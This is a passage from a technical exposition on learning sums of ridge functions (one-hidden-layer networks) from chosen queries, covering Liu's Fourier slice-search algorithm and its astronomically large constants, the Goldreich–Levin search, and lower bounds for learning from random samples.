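Suppose that we write each frequency in coordinates y₁, …, y_d along an orthonormal basis. A slice consists of the frequencies whose first k coordinates are close to chosen values c₁, …, c_k and whose other coordinates can be anything. Liu gives the slice a soft edge, so that its mass is

M = ∫ |F(y)|² exp(−K₁(y₁ − c₁)² − … − K_k(y_k − c_k)²) dy

The slice is about 1/√Kⱼ thick in coordinate j, so a larger Kⱼ makes it thinner. The experimenter can estimate M directly from values of f, without computing F everywhere and then integrating, which would be infeasible in high dimensions.

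To see how, write |F(y)|² as F(y) times its complex conjugate. Each factor is an integral over inputs, so the product is a double integral of

f^(ℓ)(x₁) · f^(ℓ)(x₂) · exp(−i y·(x₁ − x₂))

We now integrate over y before x₁ and x₂. The integral over y involves only the weight of the slice and the difference Δ = x₁ − x₂. It is the Fourier transform of a Gaussian, so it equals a Gaussian in Δ times the phase factor exp(−i c·Δ), where c = (c₁, …, c_k, 0, …, 0). With all constants included, this Gaussian is exactly the density of a random vector with variance 2Kⱼ in each of the first k coordinates and no variation in the others, so the integral over Δ is an average over random shifts.

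The two windows combine in a similar way. If x is the midpoint of x₁ and x₂, their product is exp(−‖x‖²/ℓ²)·exp(−‖Δ‖²/4ℓ²). The first of these factors is proportional to the density of a Gaussian with variance ℓ²/2 in every coordinate, so the midpoint can be random too. The result is

M = (πℓ²)^(d/2) · average of [ f(x − Δ/2) · f(x + Δ/2) · exp(−‖Δ‖²/4ℓ² − i c·Δ) ]

Liu's Algorithm 1 follows this formula. The experimenter draws a random x and Δ, queries the two points, multiplies the two answers and the known exponential together, and averages the results over many draws.

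A single wave shows why this works. If f(x) = cos(y·x), then

f(x − Δ/2) · f(x + Δ/2) = ½cos(y·Δ) + ½cos(2y·x)

Averaging over x removes the last term. The other term oscillates as Δ varies, and the phase factor cancels that oscillation only if c agrees with y (or −y) in the first k coordinates. If it does, the average is about ¼. Otherwise positive and negative values cancel and the average is close to zero. The shift Δ is zero in the remaining coordinates, so the values of y there don't affect the average, as the definition of a slice requires.

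Liu points out that the Gaussian edge matters here. If the slice had sharp edges, the integral over y would give a function of the form sin(hΔ)/Δ in each fixed coordinate, which is not a probability density because it takes negative values. Sampling from its absolute value and attaching signs afterwards would not work either, because the absolute value has an infinite integral.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number m of query pairs and on the error ε in the answers. It is convenient to express mass as a fraction of (πℓ²)^(d/2), the total mass of a function with |f(x)| = 1 everywhere. If |f(x)| ≤ 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate of this fraction is wrong by at most

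8 · (ε + √(2 ln(8/δ)/m))

With exact answers, an error of at most 0.01 and 99% confidence, this gives m = 128·ln(800)/0.0001, or about 8.6 million pairs for one slice. Neither d nor ℓ affects this number. The error is relative to the reference mass, not the mass of the slice, so a slice with a thousandth of the reference mass would be too small to detect. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs.

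The bound requires many more pairs when f is a sum of many features. If 100 responses each reach 1, f can reach 100, and the experimenter must divide it by 100 to apply the bound. That reduces the mass of each feature by a factor of 10,000. The bound then requires 10⁸ times as many pairs to measure a feature as precisely as before.

Errors in the answers affect this estimate much less than they affected the derivative estimates, because the experimenter never divides by a small step. Errors of 10⁻⁶ in the answers change the estimated fraction by at most 8×10⁻⁶. However, the queries are far apart and typically lie about ℓ√(d/2) from the origin, which is 500 when ℓ = 100 and d = 50. f must still be close to a sum of ridge functions at that distance.

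### Fixing one coordinate at a time

The search builds up a frequency vector coordinate by coordinate. Here is an example with four features in three dimensions:

f(x) = sin(2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃) + sin(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃) + sin(2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) + sin(2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

The four frequency vectors, such as (2, 1, 2), all have length 3. Each response is therefore sin(3z), and the first direction is (2, 1, 2)/3. With a wide window, the Fourier mass lies in eight small spots, at these four vectors and their opposites, and each spot contains a quarter of the reference mass.

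The experimenter picks values for the first two coordinates from a grid, say (2, 1), then tries values for the third in steps of 0.25 and measures the mass of each slice. With K = 10 in every coordinate, the slice at 2 has a mass of 0.25, the slices at 1.75 and 2.25 have 0.13, and those at 1.5 and 2.5 have 0.02. The rest have almost none. With a threshold of 0.05, the values 1.75, 2 and 2.25 pass. These neighbours belong to the same spot, so the experimenter keeps only one of them. Keeping 2 gives the vector (2, 1, 2) and the first feature direction.

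Starting from (1, 2) gives a third coordinate of −2, which completes the second feature. Starting from (−2, −1) gives the opposite of the first vector, which represents the same feature. When the search starts from (1, 1), no third coordinate passes the threshold, so it ends there.

Liu's Algorithm 2, together with the grid of starting points, does this in d dimensions:

1. Draw a random orthonormal basis b₁, …, b_d and express all frequencies in its coordinates.
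2. Lay a grid with spacing 1/(10√C₂) over the first two coordinates, out to a radius of ℓ². Leave out a disc around the origin. Every other grid point is a starting point.
3. Given c₁, …, c_k, try every multiple of 1/√(10C₂) between −ℓ² and ℓ² as the next coordinate, and estimate the mass of each slice.
4. Discard the values whose mass is below 50ε times the reference mass. From the rest, keep as many as possible that are at least 1/√(10dC₁) apart.
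5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from each value kept. When all d coordinates are fixed, scale the vector to length one and return it.

The number of starting points is polynomial but large, about 314ℓ⁶/d. For ℓ = 100 and d = 50, it is roughly six trillion. Most of these starting points do not lead to a feature direction.

The constants C₁ and C₂ set the thickness of the slices. Liu takes C₂ = ℓ²/d and C₁ = C₂^0.9, so a slice with K = C₁ is thicker than one with K = C₂. Step 3 uses C₂ for the first two coordinates and the new one, and C₁ for the coordinates in between.

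This change of thickness compensates for rounding. The value kept in step 4 may miss the centre of the spot by more than the thickness of the thin slice, so if the thickness stayed the same, every later slice would miss part of the spot. Losing half of the mass at each step, for example, would leave a fraction of only 3×10⁻³⁰ after the 98 steps of a search in 100 dimensions. Once the experimenter has chosen a coordinate, they therefore thicken the slice in that direction, so that a small miss hardly matters. Liu shows that the misses in all the coordinates together leave at least 30% of the mass near the true frequency. The slice can stay thin in the first two coordinates because their grid is fine enough to contain a point very close to any target.

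### At most one branch from each starting point

The search would take exponential time if every slice led to two or more others. An unlucky basis can cause this. For instance, features along (2, 1, 2)/3 and (2, 1, −2)/3 have the same first two coordinates, so the starting point (2, 1) would lead to both. Liu proves that in a random basis, with probability at least 1 − 1/(10n), the n lines have clearly different directions when projected onto the plane of the first two coordinates. The guaranteed margin depends on γ/(10n)³, so it is small but not exponentially small.

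The other ingredient is an upper bound on the mass of a slice that is not close to any line. Let D be the distance from the centre of the slice to the nearest line, measuring each coordinate in units of the slice's thickness. In three or more dimensions, the mass is at most

n² · exp(−¾D²)

times the reference mass. With 100 features and a threshold of one millionth, a slice can pass only if some line comes within about 5.5 thicknesses of its centre.

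Outside the excluded disc, the projected lines are far enough apart that at most one of them can be this close to a given starting point. If that is the line of vᵢ, the first two coordinates determine the position t along it, to within a small error. t in turn determines every other coordinate, since coordinate j of tvᵢ is t(vᵢ·bⱼ). All the values that pass in step 3 therefore fall within a short interval. If this interval is shorter than the spacing step 4 requires, the experimenter keeps at most one value. Each starting point then leads to a single path, which either stops early or continues until all d coordinates are fixed.

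Because of that last condition, nobody could run the algorithm with the settings for which Liu proves that it works. The length of the interval is at most of the order of dn³/(γ√C₂), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the spacing is 1/√(10dC₁). With C₁ = C₂^0.9, the interval is short enough only when C₂^0.05 exceeds a constant multiple of n³d^1.5/γ, so C₂ must grow like n⁶⁰. Even for two perpendicular features in three dimensions, the constants in the proof put C₂ far above 10¹⁰⁰. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and other exponents would weaken them. The search for the four sines worked with K = 10.

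### False directions and missed features

The upper bound on the mass of a slice also prevents the search from returning false directions. Any vector it returns has passed the threshold with all d coordinates fixed, so it lies close to a point tvᵢ on one of the lines. Liu's settings make the distance at most C₁^(−0.4), and excluding the disc makes the vector's length at least C₁^(−0.3). Scaling the vector to length one therefore gives a direction within about C₁^(−0.1) of vᵢ or −vᵢ. Excluding the disc is necessary even if the tubes do not overlap, because a tiny displacement near the origin can change the direction completely.

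The search first tests a vector when it adds the third coordinate, so the argument requires d ≥ 3. For a function on the plane, such as the triangle in the first section, the experimenter can add a third input that f ignores.

To show that the search misses no non-degenerate feature, Liu starts from the guaranteed mass between the frequencies a and B. Some frequency β in that range must have a reasonable share of it nearby, so there is a point βvᵢ around which feature i has a polynomially small but definite amount of mass. The other features might still cancel it. At any frequency, F is a sum of n contributions F₁, …, Fₙ, and they satisfy

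|F|² ≥ |Fᵢ|²/n − (the sum of |Fⱼ|² over all j other than i)

The point βvᵢ is at least βγ from every other line, so a wide window makes the terms in the bracket exponentially small. At least about 1/n of the feature's mass remains.

The random basis keeps the first two coordinates of βvᵢ out of the excluded disc, so one of the starting points is very close to them. At each later step, the experimenter tries a value within one grid step of the true coordinate, and the slice for that value contains enough of the mass around βvᵢ to pass the threshold. The experimenter may keep a neighbouring value instead, but it is close enough for the relaxed slices to contain the mass at the next step. The path therefore continues to the end and returns a direction close to vᵢ or −vᵢ.

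This argument works only if the threshold is lower than the mass of the weakest feature the experimenter wants to find. Since the threshold is proportional to ε, the errors in the answers limit what the search can detect. Liu's guarantee covers points with at least 1,000ε times the reference mass around them. With ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.1% of the reference mass, and a weak feature may have less. The experimenter must also know bounds on n, L, R, γ and ε beforehand, because these bounds determine the window, the grids and the threshold.

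Many starting points lead to the same feature, so the last step removes duplicates by keeping only directions whose angles with one another have a sine of at least γ/2. With probability at least 0.9, every remaining direction is within ε′ of some vᵢ or −vᵢ, and every response that varies by at least ε′ on [−R, R] has a direction in the list. Repeating the search and taking a majority vote can make the chance of failure as small as the experimenter wants. The experimenter can then use the directions to recover the responses.

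### The Boolean search behind the method

The idea of measuring a slice's total mass before looking inside it comes from a search that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 for use in cryptography. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour turned it into a learning algorithm in 1991. The algorithm applies to functions that take d bits, each 1 or −1, and output 1 or −1. The waves here are parities, which are products of the bits in some subset. Every such function is a weighted sum of the 2^d parities, and the squares of the weights add up to one. The task is to find every parity whose weight is at least θ in absolute value.

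*Randomness and Computation* (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026) presents the search as a walk down a tree. At level k, one branch includes bit k in the subset and the other leaves it out, so each node stands for all the parities that agree with the choices so far. The experimenter estimates from samples the sum of those parities' squared weights, and drops the node if the estimate is below ¾θ². If every estimate is accurate to within ¼θ², the search keeps every parity with a weight of θ or more, because any node containing one has a sum of at least θ². At most 2/θ² nodes survive at each level, because each survivor has a sum of at least ½θ² and all the squared weights add up to one. With 100 bits and θ = 0.1, that is 200 nodes per level and at most 40,000 tests in total, although there are about 10³⁰ parities.

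The estimator is very similar to Liu's. The experimenter draws random values for the undecided bits and two independent settings of the first k bits, queries f at both inputs, and multiplies the outputs. The experimenter then multiplies by the chosen parity of each setting, where Liu's estimator uses the phase factor. In both methods, the two queries agree in every coordinate that the search has not reached.

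According to *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021), the search returns a list of at most order 1/θ² parities, which includes every parity with weight θ or more and none with weight below θ/2. Later versions are faster and more general. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) gives a version for any function with values of size at most one, which takes on the order of d·log d queries when θ and the failure probability are fixed. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) applies the Boolean search to representations in neural networks. The Boolean search suits functions that have most of their squared weight on a few parities.

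Real-valued inputs cause several difficulties that bits do not. Queries cannot be drawn uniformly from all of space, so Liu needs a window, which blurs the lines. Frequencies have no natural upper limit, and the features all overlap near zero. The most serious difficulty is that a spot of Fourier mass can lie between two grid values of a coordinate and pass the threshold at both. With bits, each parity belongs to exactly one node per level, because a bit is either in the subset or not. Keeping both grid values at every step could turn a single spot in 100 dimensions into 2⁹⁸ branches, even though the total mass is limited.

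Liu therefore has to limit the number of branches using the geometry of the lines, instead of the total mass that Goldreich and Levin use. This makes the method less general than the Boolean search, which works for any function of d bits. Liu's search is guaranteed to stay small only if f is close to a sum of well-separated ridge functions.

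## Recovering the response functions and the full guarantee

The direction search gives the experimenter a list of unit vectors u, each close to some vᵢ or −vᵢ. They also need the curves σᵢ to reproduce f. They can recover these from the same Fourier transform, because only one feature contributes noticeably along each line away from the origin.

### Reading one response off its line

Let F again be the transform of f multiplied by the Gaussian window of width ℓ, and let S be the one-dimensional transform of σᵢ under the same window. At frequency t along vᵢ, F equals ℓ^(d−1)·S(t) plus whatever the other tubes contribute there. The experimenter therefore measures F at points tu, divides by ℓ^(d−1), and inverts the transform:

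σᵢ(z) = exp(z²/2ℓ²) · (2π)^(−1/2) ∫ S(t) exp(itz) dt

The factor in front undoes the effect of the window. If u is close to −vᵢ instead of vᵢ, the curve is mirrored, but the ridge function is the same.

Measuring F at one frequency is easier than measuring the mass of a slice. The window is proportional to the density of a Gaussian with variance ℓ² in every coordinate, so

F(y) = ℓ^d · average of [ f(x) exp(−i y·x) ]

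where x is drawn from that Gaussian. This is Liu's Algorithm 3. It takes one query per draw, and if |f(x)| ≤ 1 then with probability at least 1 − δ an average over m draws is wrong by at most

4ℓ^d · (ε + √(2 ln(8/δ)/m))

The experimenter can measure S at only finitely many frequencies, so they use a grid that stops at some cutoff B. The grid spacing has to be well below 1/ℓ, the distance over which S can change appreciably. A Lipschitz response may have corners, which make its transform decay slowly. Liu shows that leaving out all frequencies beyond B changes the curve by at most 2L√(2ℓ/B) on [−R, R]. With L = 1 and ℓ = 100, keeping this bound to 0.1 requires B = 80,000, because the bound has to hold for every Lipschitz response. For tanh, whose transform decays exponentially, a cutoff of 5 reduces the error to about 0.0005.

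The lowest frequencies are missing too, because all the tubes overlap there. Liu leaves out |t| < ℓ^(−0.9), which is 0.016 for ℓ = 100. The missing piece of the curve is nearly constant, because waves this slow hardly change between −R and R. It differs from its value at zero by at most about 0.4Rℓ^(−0.8), which is 0.01 for R = 1. S can be as large as ℓ near zero, so the missing piece can be as large as 0.8ℓ^0.1, or about 1.3, although the response itself never exceeds 1. Because the piece is nearly constant, the condition σᵢ(0) = 0 is enough to recover it to within that small difference.

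The transform of σ(z) = ½ − ½cos 3z has spikes at frequencies 3 and −3, and one at zero from the constant ½. Without the spike at zero, the inversion returns −½cos 3z, which equals −½ at z = 0. Subtracting this −½ everywhere recovers σ.

### Two windows

Since u is not exactly vᵢ, the experimenter reads the transform slightly off the true line. If the two vectors differ by Δ, the distance from the line at frequency t is about tΔ, which must be small compared with the tube's width, 1/ℓ. For example, if Δ = 0.001 and t = 5, the distance is 0.005. With ℓ = 100, the tube is 0.01 wide and the reading keeps 88% of its correct size. With ℓ = 1,000, the tube is 0.001 wide and the reading keeps less than 0.001%.

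The same problem appears in input space. At a distance ℓ from the origin, u·x and vᵢ·x can differ by as much as ℓΔ, so a small error in the direction blurs the curve more when the queries are farther from the origin.

This calls for a narrow window, whereas the search needed a wide one. Its guaranteed accuracy improves only like ℓ^(−0.18) when d is fixed, so on paper an accuracy of 0.001 takes a window nearly 10¹⁷ wide. No single width can meet both demands. Liu therefore runs the search with a width ℓ₁ and recovers the responses with a much smaller width ℓ₂, chosen so that

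ℓ₂ ≪ 1/Δ ≪ ℓ₁

Even ℓ₂ can't be too small, because the tubes must have separated by the time the frequency leaves the excluded region.

### Removing the bound on the responses

The results so far assume |σᵢ(z)| ≤ 1, which excludes ReLU. A Lipschitz function can be unbounded, but its slope is bounded, so Liu applies the result for bounded functions to the slopes.

A Lipschitz function may have corners where the slope jumps, so f needs light smoothing first. Let g(x) be the average of f(x + ηz) over a standard Gaussian vector z, with η small. This replaces each σᵢ with a slightly blurred copy ρᵢ and leaves the directions unchanged. The slope of g in a fixed direction e is then

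(v₁·e)ρ₁′(v₁·x) + … + (vₙ·e)ρₙ′(vₙ·x)

This is again a sum of ridge functions with the original directions. Its responses are bounded, since |ρᵢ′| ≤ L, and Lipschitz with constant at most about 0.8L/η. For a ReLU, ρ′ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. With η = 0.1, it rises from 0.16 at z = −0.1 to 0.84 at z = 0.1.

The experimenter has to estimate slopes from values of f, because slopes can't be queried directly. For example, averaging [f(x + ηz) − f(x)](e·z)/η over random z gives the slope of g along e. Subtracting the slope at the origin and rescaling then gives a function that satisfies the bounded theorem's conditions.

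A random e is almost surely not perpendicular to any of the features. In that case, the search and the inversion return the curve (vᵢ·e)[ρᵢ′(z) − ρᵢ′(0)] for each feature. Dividing by u·e and integrating from zero gives ρᵢ(z), apart from a constant and a multiple of z. The missing multiples of z add up to one linear function of x, whose coefficients are the gradient of g at the origin. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to work out how much of the linear part belongs to each feature, which no query could reveal.

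This is also where the condition changes from "not constant" to "not linear". The bounded theorem lets us find a direction when its response is far enough from constant. Here the response is the slope of a curve, which is constant only when the curve is a straight line. If the slope varies by at most w on [−R, R], the curve stays within wR/2 of a line. So a curve that deviates from every line by ε′ must have a slope that varies by at least 2ε′/R.

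The general theorem does not cover some features that the bounded theorem does. The response tanh(0.1z) changes by 0.2 between z = −1 and z = 1, but on that interval it stays within 0.0001 of a straight line. For R = 1 and ε′ = 0.01, the bounded theorem guarantees recovery of its direction and the general theorem does not. An experimenter who knows that a response never exceeds 1 can infer that it must level off somewhere, but without that bound cannot rule out that it keeps rising forever.

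Liu bounds the combined error from smoothing and integration by 3RdnLη, so the smoothing width η has to shrink as the number of features or dimensions grows. For 100 features in 50 dimensions, with R = L = 1, keeping this bound at ε′ = 0.1 requires η ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶. The slopes may then have a Lipschitz constant of about 120,000, and the averaging formula can multiply the errors in the answers by twice that.

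### What the theorem guarantees

Liu states the final result in two parts. Both assume that the responses satisfy σᵢ(0) = 0 and are L-Lipschitz, and that the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ. (Liu writes each term with a separate coefficient of size at most one. Here the coefficient is part of σᵢ.)

Theorem 2.7 concerns the function. For any target accuracy ε′, radius R and failure probability δ, there is a number N, polynomial in d, L, R, n, 1/γ, 1/ε′ and log(1/δ), with the following property. If the oracle's error satisfies ε < 1/N, an algorithm that makes poly(N) queries and runs in poly(N) time outputs a sum of ridge functions f̃ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

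|f(x) − f̃(x)| ≤ ε′ for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ R.

Corollary 2.8 concerns the directions. Under the same conditions and with the same kind of bound on queries and time, an algorithm outputs a list of unit vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the list contains a v′ with ‖v′ − vᵢ‖ ≤ ε′ or ‖v′ + vᵢ‖ ≤ ε′ for every feature i that passes this test:

for all real numbers a and b, some z in [−R, R] has |σᵢ(z) − (az + b)| ≥ ε′.

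A ReLU passes if R ≥ 4ε′, because the best straight-line approximation differs from it by R/4. The proof uses the direction search from the bounded case, which also excludes false directions from the list.

The two parts of the guarantee differ for weak features. A feature whose response is nearly linear on [−R, R] may be missing from the list of directions, but f̃ still reproduces its effect inside the ball because the linear term absorbs it. The list is therefore complete only down to the chosen ε′, which matters to someone who wants an inventory of features but not to someone who only wants a working copy of f.

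The theorem also assumes that the experimenter picks ε′ first, and this choice determines how accurate the answers must be. With a trained model, however, the error is usually given in advance.

### Which assumptions the result needs

Liu gives a reason for each assumption, and the reasons differ in strength.

| Assumption | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| σᵢ(0) = 0; coefficients of size at most one | Convenient | Querying the origin and subtracting secures the first; the second only fixes the scale |
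| Bounded responses | Convenient | The argument from slopes removes it |
| At least as many features as dimensions | Convenient | With fewer, a standard tensor method first finds the subspace they span |
| L-Lipschitz responses | Necessary | Otherwise queries could not approximate even a single function of one variable |
| Accuracy only inside a ball | Necessary | Finitely many queries cannot settle a function on an infinite domain |
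| Separation γ, for finding directions | Necessary | Almost identical features can cancel |
| Separation γ, for reproducing f | Unknown | Liu says only that it may not be strictly necessary |
| Error below 1/N | Unknown how small it must be | The proof uses a small enough inverse polynomial and gives no matching lower limit |

The argument for the Lipschitz condition shows that the experimenter needs some limit on how abruptly a response can change, but not that it must be this limit. A weaker one might be enough to approximate f, but the experimenter would then need another way to exclude curved polynomials to identify the directions.

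Some restriction on the error is unavoidable, because an error of ε can hide a feature whose response never exceeds ε. It is an open question how far the restriction could be relaxed, and the theorem's practical value depends on the answer.

### How large the polynomial is

A running time that is polynomial can still be hopeless, and the constants in this proof allow a rough calculation. Take the bounded case with R = L = 1 and ask for directions accurate to Δ = 0.1, which is about six degrees. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 20(R + L)/Δ, so ℓ is at least 400. It also requires the Fourier mass that each feature is sure to have to exceed the level at which the search is sure to detect it. After simplification, this becomes at least

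Δ²/(10³ℓ¹⁰) > 10³ε

With ℓ = 400, the left side is about 10⁻³¹, so ε must be below about 10⁻³⁴. If an oracle returned values near 1 in double precision, its error would be about 18 orders of magnitude too large.

The method would still be impractical with exact answers, because the search must estimate masses to the same precision by random sampling. Reaching 99% confidence for one slice would then take about 10⁶⁹ query pairs, according to the error bound for slices.

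The full requirement on ε is stricter than 10⁻³⁴, because the full inequality also subtracts a term, 4nℓ·exp(−ℓ^0.2), for interference from the other features. At ℓ = 400 this term is about 58n, which is far larger than the left side. For three features, the inequality first holds when ℓ is around 4 × 10¹², and ε must then be below about 10⁻¹³⁴.

Much of this comes from rounding that keeps the algebra short. The lemma behind the inequality has a sharper expression, in which the power of ℓ is lower and the interference fades faster. For three perpendicular features in three dimensions, which is about the easiest case, that expression works with ℓ = 10⁶ and an error of about 10⁻⁴⁰. This gains more than 90 orders of magnitude with a few lines of arithmetic, but the requirements are still too strict to meet. The condition that stops the search from branching is even stricter. The previous section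 put C₂ above 10¹⁰⁰ even for two perpendicular features, which makes ℓ larger than 10⁵⁰.

Recovering the responses adds two requirements. In the proof, readings along u are reliable only up to the frequency Δ^(−0.1), which must be at least the cutoff B. The tubes must also separate, which requires ℓ₂ ≥ (2/γ²)¹⁰. This bound is 1,024 for perpendicular features and about 10²³ for γ = 0.1. In the perpendicular case, with L = 1 and an error of 0.1 in one response, B is about 820,000 and the directions must be accurate to about 10⁻⁵⁹. On these bounds, recovering the function is far harder than finding its features to within a few degrees.

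These numbers come from a proof meant to show that no requirement grows exponentially, and Liu chose the exponents for convenience. They are not lower bounds on what an algorithm needs. Only experiments could show how well a tuned version would work on a network of moderate size, and Liu reports none. No sharper bound seems to have appeared since. A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues cites the theorem for recovery from chosen queries and leaves open what is possible with restricted responses and sampling distributions.

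### Comparing the three approaches

The older methods for overcomplete features appear much more efficient, but they require a known activation and error-free answers. An experimenter with a small ReLU network and exact arithmetic has no reason to use the Fourier search. Its advantage is that it allows a different unknown curve for every feature, places no limit on n beyond requiring the directions to be separated, and tolerates sufficiently small adversarial errors.

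Knowing more about the network can also make it possible to recover polynomial responses, which the Fourier theorem excludes. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) uses directional derivatives and Hessians to learn input-convex multi-layer networks built from polynomials.

The table compares the main theorems that cover overcomplete features with one hidden layer. The entry for slope changes describes Daniely and Granot's theorem, the one for derivatives describes the 2022 theorem of Fornasier and colleagues, and the one for the Fourier transform describes Liu's.

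| | Slope changes | Derivatives | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted responses | ReLU | One known smooth activation, with bounded offsets | Any L-Lipschitz curves, unknown and possibly all different |
| Directions | Sine of every angle at least δ, plus other regularity conditions | Random, with n up to nearly the order of d² | Sine of every angle at least γ |
| Errors in the answers | None allowed | None allowed; finite differences magnify errors by up to 4/s² for step s | Up to ε at every point, with ε below an inverse polynomial |
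| Where the queries lie | Along lines that cross every boundary, out to the farthest breakpoint | Small clusters around random points | Gaussian points, typically at distances of the order of ℓ√d |
| Number of queries | Order of n·log(1/δ) + nd | Order of d·n²·log²n | Polynomial, but astronomically large with the proof's constants |
| Output | Every unit up to its active side, and a linear remainder: an exact copy of f | Every weight vector and offset | Each direction whose response is not nearly linear, up to sign, and a copy of f accurate to ε′ in the ball |

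## What chosen queries add to random samples, and how far they reach beyond one layer

Most machine learning is passive. The learner gets random inputs, each with its output f(x), and looks for a function that predicts f well on new inputs from the same distribution. A passive learner needs less access than an experimenter who chooses every input, so an efficient passive version of Liu's algorithm would be more useful than the original. But there is strong evidence that none exists. Recovering the features accurately would make it easy to predict f, and predicting f from random samples appears to be intractable for sums of ridge functions.

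### Learning from averages

Many passive algorithms use their samples only to estimate averages. The statistical query model describes this kind of learning: the learner submits a function q(x, y) of an input and its output, and receives the average of q over the distribution, to within a tolerance τ. Estimating an average that precisely takes about 1/τ² samples, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 samples.

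A correlational query is the special case q(x, y) = g(x)·y. A learner who knows the input distribution can train a model h by gradient descent on the squared error using only correlational queries. The gradient of the average of (h(x) − y)² is twice the average of h(x)∇h(x) minus twice the average of y∇h(x). The learner can compute the first average without any outputs because it does not involve y, and each entry of the second is the answer to a correlational query.

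### Why uncorrelated candidates are hard to tell apart

Lower bounds in this model come from large families of functions that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, build such a family from ReLUs. Its smallest members use four units and two coordinates:

f₁₂(x) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), with a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

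The function f₁₂ equals √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. Changing the sign of x₁ therefore changes the sign of f₁₂ but has no effect on f₂₃, the same function of x₂ and x₃. Since x₁ and −x₁ are equally likely under a Gaussian, positive and negative values of f₁₂(x)f₂₃(x) cancel, so the two functions are uncorrelated.

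The general construction uses k of the d coordinates, with one unit for each of the 2ᵏ ways to assign signs to them. Each unit's coefficient is the product of its signs. For ReLUs, k has to be even, because the units cancel for odd k above one. Different sets of k coordinates give uncorrelated functions, because each set contains a coordinate that the other lacks. With k = 10 and d = 100, each function has 1,024 units, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ such functions.

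Suppose f is one of these functions and the learner asks for its correlation with some function g, where both are scaled to have a mean square of one. The squares of g's correlations with all the candidates add up to at most one, so at most 1/τ² candidates have a correlation above the tolerance τ. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others. An answer of zero therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, or 10,000 when τ = 0.01, and the learner needs more than a billion queries to eliminate the wrong candidates. With a smaller tolerance, each query can eliminate more candidates but needs proportionally more samples. Guessing doesn't help, because any prediction h can correlate with only a few candidates.

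In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) get a stronger bound by hiding a function in a random plane. They construct a sum F of 2k ReLUs on the plane whose first k − 1 moments are zero, so F is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below k. Each plane V in d dimensions then gives a candidate function, which applies F to the projection of x onto V. The correlation between two candidates is of the order of cᵏ, where c is the largest cosine between a vector in one plane and a vector in the other. If c = 0.05 and k = 10, the correlation is of the order of 10⁻¹³. For random planes in high dimensions, c is usually small, so exponentially many candidates can be nearly uncorrelated with each other.

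In both families, the features outnumber the dimensions of the subspace they occupy. A member of the first family with k = 10 has 512 features in ten dimensions, because the units for each pair of opposite sign patterns combine into one response, |z| or −|z|. The feature directions are well separated, with γ = 0.6, and the responses are nonlinear and Lipschitz with L = 1. Liu's theorem therefore covers this family, so chosen queries can recover its features in polynomial time.

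### A single ridge function

For a single feature, the results depend on where the outputs come from. Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, study agnostic learning, in which the outputs can follow any rule and the learner must do nearly as well as the best single unit with a ReLU, sigmoid or other non-polynomial activation. They show that anyone who could do this efficiently could also learn the hard families, by repeatedly fitting one unit to the error that the previous units left. That error is not a ridge function, so the proof needs the agnostic setting and does not show that a function f(x) = σ(v·x) is hard to learn from its own outputs.

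Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, do cover outputs that come from a ridge function, apart from a small error. Their function is

f(x) = cos(2πω w·x)

where w is an unknown unit vector and the frequency ω is at least 2√d. Under Gaussian inputs w·x has a standard deviation of one, so with d = 100 and ω = 20 it typically ranges over dozens of periods, and an output says little about which period it came from. Song and colleagues prove that if adversarial errors of size 1/poly(d) affect the outputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict f better than trivially, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The problem is to approximate the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors.

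The samples contain enough information to learn f, so the difficulty is computational. Song and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm that learns f from on the order of d·log(ω/β) samples when the errors are at most a small constant β.

Choosing the inputs removes this difficulty. The Hessian of f at the origin is −4π²ω²wwᵀ, which determines w up to sign. Measuring it takes 5,151 queries when d = 100, all within a fraction of a period of the origin. With ω = 20 and a step of 0.005, errors of 10⁻⁵ in the answers change a typical entry by about 1%. The Lipschitz constant 2πω is only about 126 here, so Liu's theorem also applies to this function when the errors are a small enough inverse polynomial. Song and colleagues' hardness result holds for every inverse polynomial, including errors of that size. If the lattice assumption is true, this task is feasible with chosen inputs and infeasible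 with random ones, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

The table lists the bounds, all for standard Gaussian inputs. Ω(k) means at least a constant multiple of k, and ε′ is the target accuracy.

| Work | Function to learn | Algorithms covered | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Sum of m ReLUs or sigmoids; exact outputs | Correlational queries | d^Ω(log m) queries, unless the tolerance is below d^(−Ω(log m)) |
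| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Sum of k ReLUs with coefficients of either sign | Correlational queries | Tolerance d^(−Ω(k)), or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries |
| Goel, Gollakota and Klivans | Best-fitting single ReLU; arbitrary outputs | All statistical queries | Tolerance below d^(−(1/ε′)^b), or at least ε′·2^(d^c) queries, for constants b and c between 0 and ½ |
| Song and colleagues | One cosine with frequency at least 2√d; errors of size 1/poly(d) | All polynomial-time algorithms | Not learnable, if lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |

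### What the lower bounds leave open

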